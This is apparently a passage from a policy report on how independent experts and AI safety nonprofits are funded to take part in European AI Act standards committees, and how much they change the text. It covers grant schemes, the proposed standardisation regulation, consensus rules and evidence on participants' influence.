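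Funders have good reasons to prefer short grants. A committee may get stuck, a participant may prove ineffective, and priorities in AI safety can change a lot in five years. A funder could keep some of the flexibility of short grants by promising money for the whole project and reviewing it at fixed stages, such as the end of the working draft and the end of the enquiry. It would stop paying if the committee dropped the project or the expert stopped attending, but not merely because nothing had been published yet.

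The funder would also have to accept other signs of progress. In the first year, these could include joining the mirror committee, attending regularly and submitting proposals. After the enquiry opens, the nonprofit can show the funder the public draft and explain which clauses it worked on. The funder could ask another committee member whether the expert's contributions were useful, as long as the answer stays within the confidentiality rules. This evidence is weaker than a published report under the nonprofit's name, and a funder that ranks all its grantees by visible output will still prefer the report.

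Radauer and colleagues describe other ways to deal with the mismatch. Consecutive projects can carry the work forward, and a proposal can set separate schedules for the research and the standard. A project can also aim for a faster document, such as a CEN Workshop Agreement, which does not need the full consensus of a European standard. A workshop agreement gives a short grant a visible result, and a later standard might use its text. However, it is not a European standard, so it cannot give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A safety nonprofit that chose this option would get its document sooner but have less influence on what the law requires.

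### Which remedies help whom

A citable background paper carries the researcher's name, which the standard does not, and may come out before the standard. This is most useful to a postdoc, who needs a publication before their contract ends. It works best when the proposal to the committee contains new research, such as a new way to test a model.

But much of what a committee needs is not new. Suppose a draft lets companies claim an error rate below 1% after 50 test cases without an error. If the cases are independent and represent real use, 50 without an error show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299. Pointing this out could greatly improve the standard, but a journal would reject it because statisticians have long known it. The researcher could put it in a technical report, which others can cite, but a hiring panel may ignore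 the report.

Writing a paper takes extra hours, and someone still has to defend the proposal in the committee. Radauer and colleagues found that many researchers with little experience of standards confuse publishing a paper that proposes common parameters with formal standards work.

Letters of attribution would be a simpler way to deal with anonymity. A convenor or national standards body could confirm in writing that a researcher edited a section, led the work on a clause or attended for three years. Members may already list their committee seat on a CV, but a letter from someone else is more credible. Such letters would also fit the Commission's advice to standards bodies on tracking contributions.

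The national body would often be a better choice than the convenor to sign the letter, because the convenor may work for a company whose proposals the researcher opposed. The letter should also describe the work instead of counting accepted comments, since a count would reward someone who corrects fifty punctuation errors more than someone who spends a year getting one requirement changed. Even with a letter describing the work, the university can still decide that the work doesn't matter.

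Changing promotion criteria would address that problem directly. It would help lecturers and junior professors most, because they will seek promotion at the university where they already work. Postdocs usually have to move, so their next employer's criteria matter more to them, and their current university cannot change those. Full professors would benefit less because they have few promotions left. New criteria could also attract people who join a committee to improve their CVs and contribute little, so universities should ask for evidence of the work, such as a letter of attribution.

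Teaching relief gives a professor time instead of credit. Dropping one course might free 120 hours a year, which is enough to work on five standards in a quiet year but far too little in the busiest year. Universities also plan teaching by the semester, while comment resolution may start late or run over, so the free hours may come at the wrong time. Relief doesn't help a postdoc who doesn't teach or a nonprofit researcher, whose employer would need to drop other work.

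Teaching relief is also the only one of the four remedies with a substantial direct cost. At €60 an hour, replacing 120 hours of teaching costs €7,200 a year. A university has little reason to spend this money unless a ministry or an outside funder repays it.

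## Who pays for independent participants now

Most independent participants depend on their employers to pay for their committee hours. The Berlin professor's university does so from public money, while the nonprofit probably uses grants it received for other work. A few outside funders pay for standards work directly, but the longest-running scheme supports only organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. The clearest example of support for an AI safety group is a single $200,000 grant.

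### Public money

The EU's 2012 standardisation regulation allows the European Commission to fund the four Annex III organisations. ANEC, which represents consumers, also receives money from the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), whose members include Norway and Switzerland. SBS and two other small-business associations said in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that this financing covers both the organisations' running costs and experts' participation in drafting. It can therefore support staff who work on a standard from first draft to publication.

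But the four organisations have to cover every subject on which Europe writes standards. In the summer of 2026, 17 draft standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of connected products, went out for comment, according to Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026). Spending eight hours on each draft would take an organisation 136 hours, or 17 working days. The same staff have to divide their time between AI and products such as smart toys and password managers.

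The money is also less secure than its long history suggests. ANEC has asked the EU to provide "stable EU/EFTA funding" under the revised regulation. The EU's current seven-year budget ends in 2027, so the four organisations will have to argue for their grants again whatever happens to the regulation.

A researcher outside these organisations can apply to StandICT, which uses EU money to support individual experts. ANEC recommends that civil society groups wanting to join JTC 21 seek funding from StandICT, national ministries or private foundations. An individual award helps someone whose employer has no budget for standards work, though a postdoc would still need the employer's permission to spend work hours on it.

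A small award does not replace a salary. At the €60 an hour assumed earlier, €5,000 pays for 83 hours of an expert's time, or about 5% of a working year. Following five standards takes an average of 216 hours a year under the middle estimate, so the money would run out in less than five months. It could instead pay for travel to three European plenaries at €1,500 each. The award is therefore most useful to someone whose employer already covers the hours. StandICT makes its awards through calls with deadlines, so applicants should check that a call is open and which costs it covers before budgeting for the money.

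National schemes often have purposes other than funding independent participants. France's research tax credit goes to companies. Germany's WIPANO programme supports the transfer of knowledge through patents and standards, which suits a laboratory that has developed a new test and wants a committee to adopt it. A researcher who wants to spend three years correcting other people's drafts has no comparable result to transfer, and would probably find it harder to present the work as a project.

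The lack of national funding matters because a safety nonprofit normally gets its seat through a national body, while the EU's grants go to European organisations. At a March 2026 hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum said that civil society faces financial barriers, particularly at national level (EESC, 2026).

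### Money from foundations

Private foundations have paid specifically for work on AI standards. From 2022 to 2024, the Mercator Foundation financed a project by ANEC and the consumer organisation BEUC to get consumers' interests into these standards and to help other civil society groups join the work. ANEC's guide for these groups explains the routes into JTC 21 and warns that drafting takes a lot of time and money.

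In 2025 the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from several foundations, paid for an ANEC task force of nine consumer experts from eight EU countries. At their first meeting, in Brussels on 28 and 29 April, they trained on AI standards and met representatives of the Commission's AI Office and CEN-CENELEC's management centre. ANEC planned for them to follow and contribute to JTC 21's work, nationally and at European level, for the rest of the year.

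Recruiting in eight countries gives consumers some of the advantage that multinationals already have. Countries hold the votes, so experts who make the same case in eight mirror committees may achieve more than they would together in one working group. ANEC had earlier asked a coalition of 15 groups for help with wording, and none replied. People who have joined a task force and received training are more likely to answer.

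The timing was less favourable, as the task force began almost two years after the Commission requested the standards. ANEC described it as active until the end of 2025, but the public enquiry on EN 18286 closed on 22 January 2026, and the other requested standards were further behind. Unless the fund renewed its support or the experts continued without it, ANEC would have lost the experts just before comment resolution, the stage that takes the most hours.

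ANEC does not give the size of the grant or say whether it paid the experts for their time. Their time alone would not have been expensive. If each of the nine experts had followed one standard for two to ten hours a month from May to December, they would have spent 144 to 720 hours in total. At €60 an hour, that is €8,640 to €43,200, excluding travel, training and a coordinator.

ANEC also received learning and development funding to train civil society groups on fundamental rights and the AI Act standards. The session on 3 October 2025 lasted two and a half hours. One planned result was a checklist for comparing a draft with the Act's requirements during public enquiry. People who can spare only a few hours can use such a checklist without having followed the drafting. The timing was useful because the working group agreed the draft of EN 18286 eleven days after the session. But if a standard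 skips the formal vote, comments based on the checklist may have to wait for the second edition.

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety research, recommended a grant of $200,000 to the AI Standards Lab. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists the purpose as support for "the development of AI standards and risk management frameworks". Its public entry has no date, duration or results, and doesn't show whether the money paid salaries or whether the lab could have done the same work without the grant.

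The lab is a remote group with contributors around the world, who turn current methods of managing AI risks into material that standards committees can use directly. Some of what they write is public and some is confidential. The lab recruits volunteers for continuing work that they largely organise themselves. Some of its work is therefore unpaid, though it is unclear from this how much.

At an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, the grant is worth about €174,000. This would pay a researcher in Germany to work full-time for 1.8 years, or cover the earlier estimate of €144,500 for five years' work on five standards, including travel, with almost €30,000 left over. It is a large sum for a small nonprofit and far more than an individual award of a few thousand euros.

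Volunteers can do some of the work that such a grant would otherwise pay for. Someone without a committee seat can search the literature for ways to test a system's robustness and write a proposal based on published research. A colleague with a seat can then submit it. But the volunteer cannot read the confidential draft or answer objections in the meeting, and may leave before the committee discusses the proposal. The lab still needs a few people who can stay for years, and a salary matters most for them.

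### Why AI safety groups fall between the schemes

A nonprofit that studies AI safety fits none of the four interests the Annex III organisations represent, so it cannot receive the EU's most stable funding. It could instead work through one of those organisations. ANEC invites people with an interest in AI to join its Digital Society working group, which briefs the experts who represent ANEC in JTC 21. A researcher who tests recruitment software could offer similar help to ETUC, since the software affects workers.

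This works when the researcher's subject and the organisation's mandate overlap. A researcher might want better evidence that an AI system controlling a power grid fails safely, which would help protect everyone in the area, including people who have no dealings with the company that runs it. ANEC might take up the point because households buy electricity, but would have to weigh it against its other consumer priorities. The researcher would also represent consumers in the committee, even where a safety argument conflicted with consumers' interests.

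A safety nonprofit can also take part through national delegations, as SaferAI has done, but a national seat does not come with an EU operating grant. The nonprofit has to pay for the work from its general budget or persuade a foundation to fund it.

Participation may also cost more than the salary of an existing researcher. ANEC advises that many civil society groups will need to contract a specialist because their staff lack the right technical knowledge. At €150 an hour, close to what DIN charges for its secretariat staff, the 216 hours for one standard would cost €32,400, compared with the €12,960 estimated for an employee. AI safety nonprofits are more likely than consumer groups to have the expertise in-house. If they do, they need money to cover the researcher's other work, which usually costs less than hiring a consultant.

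The table shows how far each funding source could help such a nonprofit.

| Source | Recipient | What it supports | Period | Use to an AI safety nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and EFTA | Annex III organisations | Running costs and experts' participation | Continuing, subject to budgets | None directly |
| StandICT | Individual experts | Work on digital standards | Set by each call | Might help one employee |
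| Mercator Foundation | ANEC and BEUC | Consumers' interests in AI standards | 2022–2024 | A public guide |
| European AI & Society Fund | ANEC | Task force of nine consumer experts | 2025 | Only through ANEC |
| Open Philanthropy | AI Standards Lab | AI standards and risk management frameworks | Not published | Direct, for the lab that received it |

Only the last grant was made for the sake of safety. Foundations can choose whom to support, so they could fill the gap without a change in the law. But an applicant who doesn't fit an existing scheme has to convince a funder that standards work is worth paying for. If the funder has no staff who know how a mirror committee works, a small nonprofit has to explain this before it can discuss the budget.

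### The proposed standardisation regulation

The EU could also close part of the gap by changing the regulation. The Commission had planned to present a revision by the end of September 2026, in a package known as the European Product Act, according to *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, a notice from KAN, a German body that deals with standards and occupational safety. On 6 October the Commission proposed a new regulation, COM(2026) 780, which would repeal the one from 2012, the law firm MAAK reports. A separate act in the same package is to cover market surveillance and conformity assessment.

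A major aim of the revision is to develop standards faster. EPRS (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, notes that the Commission's evaluation of the existing regulation highlighted the system's slow pace, and that the EU lists delays in standard-setting among the ten worst barriers in the single market. The Commission estimates that its measures, which include clearer deadlines, would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

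Finishing a standard in four years instead of six would make long-term funding easier to arrange. With two-year grants, a nonprofit would need one renewal instead of two to stay on the committee throughout. If 80% of renewals succeed, its chance of continuous funding would rise from 64% to 80%. But if the standard still took 216 hours of work, the monthly average would rise from 3 hours to 4.5, which is manageable for a funded participant but harder for a researcher who fits the work into evenings.

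According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal would also strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities can take part effectively, and would add requirements on transparency and accountability. How much this helps will depend on what the bodies must do to comply. Invitations, training and hybrid meetings would all improve access, but a standards body could provide all three without paying participants for their time.

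Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports a more concrete duty for national bodies, which would have to make participation cheaper for small and medium-sized enterprises. The Berlin nonprofit might benefit, because the EU usually defines an enterprise by its economic activity, not its legal form. A nonprofit that sells tests or advice could qualify, but one funded entirely by donations might not. Even if DIN waived its entire fee, the nonprofit would save only about a third of what it needs to follow one standard remotely.

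The future of the EU's grants is less certain. SBS, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation were pleased that the proposal broadly keeps the current framework for including stakeholders, although it seems to move the list of the four organisations from Annex III to Annex II. If the framework stays the same, an AI safety group will remain outside it. The three associations also said it was "paramount" to maintain the financing, which suggests they do not consider it guaranteed.

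They also worried that the proposal seems to limit stakeholder representatives to standards the Commission has requested. The representatives could still take part in most of the AI Act work, but they might no longer be able to use EU money to influence SC 42's texts before JTC 21 considers adopting them.

Free access to standards competes with support for participants for the same budget. Following the recent court rulings, the Commission proposes public repositories for standards developed under EU law, which would reduce the standards bodies' sales income. The associations warned that the cost must not reduce support for experts in technical committees. Free access saves a researcher perhaps a few hundred euros per standard, so researchers would be worse off if they lost even a small participation grant as a result.

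The proposal also allows the Commission to give some requests to designated organisations outside the three recognised European bodies. The small-business associations fear that this will fragment the system, and a nonprofit that already struggles to follow one committee would have reason to share that fear. The change might also help such a nonprofit. ANEC points out that organisations can join IEEE, an international engineering association that writes standards, directly instead of through a national body. At present, they can influence the AI Act only indirectly through IEEE, because the Commission addressed its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC alone. If the Commission gave part of a future request to a body like IEEE, a safety nonprofit could take part without waiting for a national delegation to nominate it.

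Some consumer and disability groups wanted the public sector to do more of the standards work. ANEC asked the Commission to replace the outside consultants who assess harmonised standards with a permanent team of legal, technical, consumer and accessibility experts. Moledo del Río went further and argued that an accountable body with balanced representation should develop the standards that support EU policy. Either change could create salaried posts for independent specialists, who would not have to raise money for every project.

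The Commission has kept its partnership with private standards bodies. It also proposes an Expert Centre on European Standardisation to provide "strategic steering", according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. This steering could influence which standards Europe requests and when, but it would not add independent experts to the groups that write them.

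The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on the regulation and can change it. The EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* calls for adequate funding and training for small firms, trade unions and civil society. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which the three small-business associations published on 3 December, asks for stronger representation of their members. AI safety groups could ask for a fifth category or for grants to independent researchers in the same negotiations. Any money they won would come too late for the first editions of the AI Act standards, which CEN and CENELEC had aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

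## Whether independent participants change the text

Paying for a researcher's time lets them attend committee meetings, but the public benefits only if the standard turns out better as a result. That improvement is much harder to establish than attendance.

Suppose a draft clause lets a company claim an error rate below 1% after 50 test cases without an error. A statistician is present if she joins the working group. She has a voice if she submits a comment explaining that the claim needs 299 cases and the group discusses it. She has influence if the published clause requires 299 cases and would have required 50 without her.

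A membership list shows who took part, and a file of comments with the group's decisions shows what they proposed and how the group responded. Measuring a participant's influence would also require knowing what the standard would have said without them. The best available evidence is a dated draft with the old wording, a comment proposing the new wording, and a later draft that adopts it. Even this can mislead, because if three national bodies had also asked for 299 cases, the statistician probably made little difference. The drafts also wouldn't show whether she had informally talked a colleague out of a bad proposal.

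### How one expert can matter

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus need not be unanimous. *Standard Setting*, an online guide to the AI Act standards (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2025), says that JTC 21's working groups aim for unanimous agreement among experts and settle for consensus if they can't reach it. An expert with a good argument who keeps attending can therefore hold up a draft, and the others may find it easier to add a sentence than to keep arguing.

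The definition also limits this power, because someone, usually the convenor, must judge whether the opposition comes from an "important part" of the interests concerned. A trade union confederation has a better claim to count as one than a single professor does.

Objecting also works better for keeping text out of a standard than for getting it in. A company that dislikes a mandatory test can keep objecting until the group drops the requirement, while a researcher who wants the test needs the others to agree. Pouget and colleagues note that a working group may settle a dispute by leaving out the controversial material. In an AI Act standard, the text may then fail to cover everything the Commission requested. A researcher who can show that the Act requires a clause therefore has a stronger position than one who argues only that it is good practice.

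Editors and project leaders have more power than ordinary members because they draft the text. If a group agrees that providers must test a system regularly, the editor has to turn this into a requirement, and may write "every year" or "after every significant update". The other members can change the wording, but only if they notice the problem and suggest something better. An editor who used the position to insert personal views would soon lose the group's trust, so the advantage is probably greatest in the first draft, before the group has agreed on much.

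SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, already holds such positions. AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*, a profile on a British website about AI standards, lists SaferAI's head of standardisation as co-project leader of JTC 21's risk management standard. He also edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, an SC 42 document on benchmarking and red teaming large language models. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* says he also leads a preliminary SC 42 project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. The risk management standard addresses the first item in the Commission's request and covers harm to individuals, groups and society, according to the proposal on BSI's website. SaferAI therefore helps to lead the AI Act standard closest to its concerns. However, the profiles are self-reported, and while they show Gealy's roles, they don't identify any clause that changed because of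 him.

A newcomer can influence the text more easily when few participants write. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux* (2026), report more than 1,000 experts in JTC 21, far above earlier estimates, but an officer in one national committee thought that at most five people there wrote any text. Someone who brings a finished paragraph saves the rest of the group from drafting one, and the discussion may well start from that paragraph.

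A Commission policymaker told Hennessy and Mügge that substance and knowledge, rather than political pressure, win arguments in standards work. Hennessy and Mügge also found that influence often depends on a person's reputation and how much effort they put into a particular point. These findings are encouraging for specialists, but they come from a small set of off-the-record interviews that other researchers cannot check.

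Outsiders have the best chance of supplying the first text when a project is new. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited researchers, among others, to join an INCITS project on the risks specific to the most capable AI systems. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, endorsed the project in the same announcement. A university researcher who joined would work alongside companies with a direct interest in the result, but on the subject AI safety researchers know best.

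### What works against a lone expert

A researcher who persuades the working group still depends on how countries vote. A 2022 EU amendment reserves decisions on Commission-requested standards for the national standards bodies, which Hennessy and Mügge say gives member states a decisive role. The Commission was mainly worried about ETSI, where it said some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies representing the entire stakeholder community. But companies can still join the mirror committees that determine each country's position.

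Chiara Giovannini of ANEC told the Ada Lovelace Institute that civil society groups may have a vote in a mirror committee too, but industry usually or always outnumbers them. She found it even harder to influence the vote on a standard than its content. In the High-Level Forum survey, SBS found that about 90% of national bodies tracked representation, yet 60% had no measures to deal with a gap. Consumer groups and trade unions were also more likely than companies to take part through advisory groups and management boards, where they can discuss a national body's policies but don't write standards.

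National voting can sometimes help an independent expert. Pouget and colleagues point out that if a working group flatly rejects a country's comment at the enquiry, it risks a "no" from that country in the formal vote. The group therefore has more reason to take the 299-case requirement seriously if the statistician persuades her mirror committee to submit it as a national comment. The accelerated procedure weakens this incentive, because a country whose comment is ignored may not get a second vote.

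Existing international standards also limit what researchers can change. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the European bodies generally cannot write a standard that conflicts with an international one on the same subject. They can adopt the international text with or without changes. Hennessy and Mügge count 82 AI standards that SC 42 had published or started by November 2025. About 20 of them overlapped with JTC 21's programme and were marked as contributing to harmonised standards. A researcher who wants to change a definition in one of those texts has to persuade European countries to depart from wording that many of them have already approved.

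Adopting an international standard doesn't always end European work on the same subject. The Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, and the international and European committees have divided the work on logging. In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international logging standard had reached its final draft and was on its way to European adoption as JTC 21's own logging standard went to enquiry. Someone who worked only in JTC 21 could still comment on the European text but was too late to have much influence on the international one.

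Companies also understandably prefer what they already do. Bitkom's *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, asks for the standards to use existing industry practices wherever possible, partly to avoid inconsistencies. This lowers costs, but it is a poor rule when the existing practice is the problem. Giovannini described an international standard on how hot the surfaces of household appliances may get. ANEC had a seat and had collected strong evidence from specialists in burns hospitals that the usual limits were unsafe. The industry representatives still preferred to keep those limits, and the limits stayed the same. Giovannini believes that safer materials would have cost too much.

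### Changes in AI standards

In interviews that the Ada Lovelace Institute held in 2022, two civil society experts described how little text their organisations had changed. Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC commented on a 60-page standard and found his organisation's suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled that ANEC had contributed to one standard for six years and changed one line.

David Filip, who then worked for Huawei, said that even industry experts are "lucky" if one to three lines of their own survive the editing. By that measure, ETUC's footnote is a fairly ordinary result for one participant. A single line can also matter a great deal, and counting lines would give the same weight to a change from "should" to "shall" as to a corrected comma. Both organisations also have an interest in how their record looks, since they need to show funders that the work is worthwhile and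 that they need more money to do it properly.

Filip, who convened SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, said that Saint-Aubin had helped to shape the plan for its future standards. Saint-Aubin had pointed out where the group could support the UN's goal on decent work, while the other members concentrated on the goal for industry and innovation. Filip worked for a company and had little to gain from praising a trade unionist, so his account is better evidence than Saint-Aubin's own would have been. Changing which standards a group plans to write may matter more than changing a sentence in one of them.

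The clearest claim of influence comes from Ansgar Koene, who chaired an IEEE group writing a standard on algorithmic bias. He said that participants without computer science backgrounds had the idea for annexes on cultural differences in bias and on the law in different jurisdictions, and that the standard would not have included these annexes otherwise. They also led the work of identifying who might be affected beyond the groups that the law specifically protects. Unlike most accounts, Koene's covers what would have happened without these participants. But some of them may have worked for companies, and an annex does not necessarily add a requirement.

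AI safety groups can point to fewer results so far. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reported after SC 42's Sydney meeting that two international standards on AI testing now cite its benchmarks as examples. This is MLCommons's own claim, but anyone with copies of the standards can check it. Companies do not have to use a benchmark just because a standard cites it as an example. MLCommons also has technology companies as members, so it isn't independent of industry in the way a university is.

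Reports to funders can be even vaguer. StandICT.eu's *James Davenport*, a profile of an expert the scheme funded, says his work will bring coherence to European and international cybersecurity standards and contribute research on attacks specific to AI. Both aims are sensible, but the profile describes expected results and names no clause, so a funder could not use it to tell whether the money had changed anything. None of these accounts identifies a requirement in an AI Act standard that a safety researcher added or strengthened.

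In the High-Level Forum survey, SBS found that 50% of environmental NGOs named lack of influence as an obstacle, compared with 20% of large companies. Experts representing societal groups said they often felt isolated in technical discussions and unable to change the consensus. Most people who complained blamed the imbalance of roles and representation in the committees.

The NGO percentages are based on very few organisations. NGOs of all kinds made up about 14 of the 161 stakeholders, so half of the environmental NGOs is at most seven organisations. Medium-sized companies (75%) and micro-enterprises (66%) complained at higher rates than the NGOs, so being small may matter as much as speaking for the public. The answers also measure frustration, which depends on what respondents had hoped to achieve.

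There are some questions that no participant in JTC 21 can settle. Koene told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the committee's experts "dance around" phrases in the Act such as "appropriate level of accuracy", because they feel they have no right to set society's norms. They prefer to write procedures and documentation requirements and leave the thresholds to public authorities. Davenport gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. No British or EU law specifies whether the shortlist should contain equal numbers of men and women or match their ratio in the applicant pool, and he thought it unreasonable to expect a standards committee to decide.

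These interviews took place before most of the drafting, so practice may have changed. If it hasn't, a safety researcher would probably fail to get a maximum error rate into a standard, however good the argument. The 299-case requirement is more likely to be accepted, because it specifies the evidence a company needs for a claim without deciding how many errors society should accept.

### ISO 26000 and other standards

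The best data come from outside AI, from ISO 26000, which gives organisations guidance on social responsibility, including labour practices and human rights. ISO set up a special working group for it in 2005 and brought in six categories of participants: industry, government, consumers, labour, NGOs, and a mixed category for services, support, research and others. ISO also published the comments on the drafts, which JTC 21 does not do.

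The group was large and unusually diverse. A list from February 2007 names 364 experts and observers. Of these, 91 (25%) were from industry, 77 from the mixed category, 67 from governments, 63 from NGOs, 41 from consumer groups and 25 from labour. Some participants received funding. By September 2008, when the draft moved to the committee stage, ISO (2008) counted 386 experts from 76 countries and 33 liaison organisations at one meeting in Santiago.

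Balzarova and Castka (2012), in *Stakeholders’ Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development*, compared all 2,052 comments on one working draft with the next draft. They scored a comment 1 if the group accepted it or it had a significant effect on the new draft, 0 if its effect was partial or it asked for no change, and −1 if the group did not accept it. The ratio of accepted to rejected comments did not differ significantly between stakeholder categories. They still concluded that industry had the most influence, because it submitted the most comments.

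Suppose the group accepts 40% of the comments from every category of participant. A category that submits 1,000 comments gets 400 accepted, while one that submits 100 gets 40, so the larger category shapes ten times as much of the text even though both were treated fairly. Equal acceptance rates are fairly good news for independent participants, because they suggest that the main problem was how much these participants could write, which paid hours would help with, and that the group did not dismiss comments because of who sent them.

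However, the score gives equal weight to a spelling correction and a new human rights requirement. It also counts a comment as accepted if it supported wording that was already in the draft and stayed, so a group whose members liked the draft could score well without changing the text. NGOs could have had the same acceptance rate as industry and still lost every major dispute. Academics also cannot be separated from consultants and others in the mixed category.

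The stakes were lower than in JTC 21 as well. Before the working group started, ISO dropped the idea of certifying companies against the standard after finding strong disagreement about it. Balzarova and Castka note that this made the project acceptable to many participants. An AI Act standard sets out what a company can do to gain a presumption of conformity, so companies have more reason to resist a costly clause. Equal treatment of comments on a voluntary guide is therefore weak evidence that JTC 21 treats everyone's comments equally.

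The open design did not remove the cost of taking part either. In a paper on ISO's plans for social responsibility standards, IISD, a Canadian research institute on sustainable development, argued that ISO had to do more than offer opportunities to participate, and should take some responsibility for the shortage of money and staff that kept stakeholders away.

Telecoms figures are less useful here because they tend to measure who belongs to a standards body, not who changes the text. *In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, published by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, reports the 2022 membership of 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks. EU companies made up 28% of members, American companies 21% and Chinese companies 15%. ECIPE takes this as a sign that European and American companies still drive new standards. But a member company may submit hundreds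 of proposals or none, and the shares don't show whose proposals ended up in the text.

In internet and other information technology, people also expect more of standards than has been measured. Andersdotter and Olejnik (2021) observe in *Policy strategies for value-based technology standards* that people increasingly see standards as a way to build politically chosen values into technology. A committee may mention privacy or accessibility in its goals but leave out the requirement that would protect them, so a fair test has to look at the standard's clauses.

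### The case for letting the Commission preside

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, argued in 2025 that contested standards should not depend on who can afford to attend meetings. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* covers their report. They accept that the existing system works well for making products compatible and setting minimum levels of health and safety. But they argue that an AI provider's interests may conflict directly with those of the people its system affects. Companies with money and staff can then steer the content of standards towards their commercial interests, and there is too little public scrutiny to stop them.

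They propose two tracks. The European standards bodies would keep the work on compatibility and basic safety. The Commission would oversee the drafting of standards that affect many groups and attract serious political disagreement, and would issue them as common specifications after an open public process. Yeung saw JTC 21's missed deadline of August 2025 as an opportunity to start.

JTC 21's own members provide some of the best support for this proposal. If they believe they have no right to decide how much discrimination or inaccuracy is acceptable, a public authority should probably decide it. Adding more independent experts to the committee would not solve that problem, because they have no democratic mandate either.

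The claim about industry's influence is harder to assess. Yeung and Shaw show that companies have the means and the motive to weaken a standard, but not that any particular AI clause is weaker as a result. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in 2023 that nothing suggested JTC 21 was following industry practice despite evidence that alternatives were better, though drafting had barely begun. Commission officials have since become unusually active. Hennessy and Mügge understand from their interviews that officials intervened when drafts in JTC 21 and SC 42 did not match the Act, but they treat this cautiously because they had few sources.

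*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warns that the procedures for drafting common specifications are unclear and need safeguards. Companies could lobby the Commission as they now attend committees, and officials would still need specialists to tell them how many test cases an error claim requires. Advising officials would take up a university researcher's time, as committee work does.

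It is also unclear who would handle much of AI safety. A test of whether an AI system fails safely when it controls a power grid could fall to the standards bodies because it concerns basic health and safety, or to the Commission because it affects millions of people who never chose the system and whose interests may conflict with its provider's. Yeung and Shaw themselves call for more work on the criteria. The Commission said in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications for the AI Act, so independent experts who want to influence the requirements still have to deal with JTC 21.

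### Whether token participation does harm

An independent participant may help a weak standard look legitimate. According to CADE, JTC 21's plenary in Stavanger reaffirmed the importance of involving civil society so that the standards uphold equality and human rights. The Commission has also cited the committee's makeup in its defence. Suppose a company proposes a weak clause, and a nonprofit expert argues against it for two years and loses. The standard then appears as the work of a committee that included civil society. Because the minutes are confidential, the public can see that the nonprofit took part but not that it objected.

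Filip told the Ada Lovelace Institute that including everyone with an interest makes a consensus more durable, since fewer people object later. He meant this as an advantage, and it is if the concerns of previously excluded groups have changed the text. If they haven't, participation may only have used up the time and energy of the people most likely to criticise the result.

One argument for taking part is that the committee will publish a standard anyway. A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity whether or not a safety researcher helped to write it, and job applicants gain nothing if the researcher stays away. Even a gain as small as ETUC's footnote leaves the text slightly better. Members also learn early where a draft falls short of the law, which helps them write useful comments at the enquiry. The Commission can still decline to cite a weak standard after the committee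 finishes. Giovannini worked on a lift standard for which mainly manufacturers' representatives chose a button colour contrast that was too low for visually impaired people. The Commission declined to cite the standard because it did not meet the accessibility requirements.

This reply is convincing when the participant gets the text changed, or when the standard would have looked equally respectable without them. It is weaker when the committee needs a civil society member to appear balanced but gives that member no real chance to affect the text. Refusing to join would then put some pressure on the committee, but only if many organisations refused together, because the committee would hardly miss one nonprofit when others already attend.

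Independent participants' influence on the text depends partly on whether they can object in public. ANEC and ETUC can record a formal opinion on a draft and appeal against decisions, although Giovannini finds appeals too much work to use often. A safety researcher in a national delegation has neither right, but can publish a critique once the enquiry opens. A researcher willing to do this lends less credibility to a bad text than one who stays silent to keep good relations with the group. A funder could make public criticism easier by promising to continue the grant even if the researcher opposes the standard publicly.

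Giovannini argues that governments should either pay for enough civil society experts to represent the public properly or stop using standards to carry out public policy.

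## The argument for spending safety money on participants

Until governments do either, private funders of AI safety could pay for the missing experts. The argument that they should has five premises:

1. The standards will shape what developers of dangerous AI systems do.
2. Some safety knowledge is mature enough to write into a standard, and the committees would otherwise leave it out.
3. One more independent participant makes it more likely to go in.
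4. Independent participants are missing because of money, not because of a shortage of eligible people, credit or entry rights.
5. The gain is larger than what the same money and people would achieve elsewhere.

### What safety researchers have written

Peter Cihon made an early version of the case in an April 2019 report for the Center for the Governance of AI, which he summarised in *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He worried that labs and countries competing to build advanced AI would neglect safety. He argued that international standards could build trust between competitors, spread safe practices and encourage labs to share information about dangers. He noted that the leading labs were absent from the committees and asked forum readers with relevant expertise to get involved.

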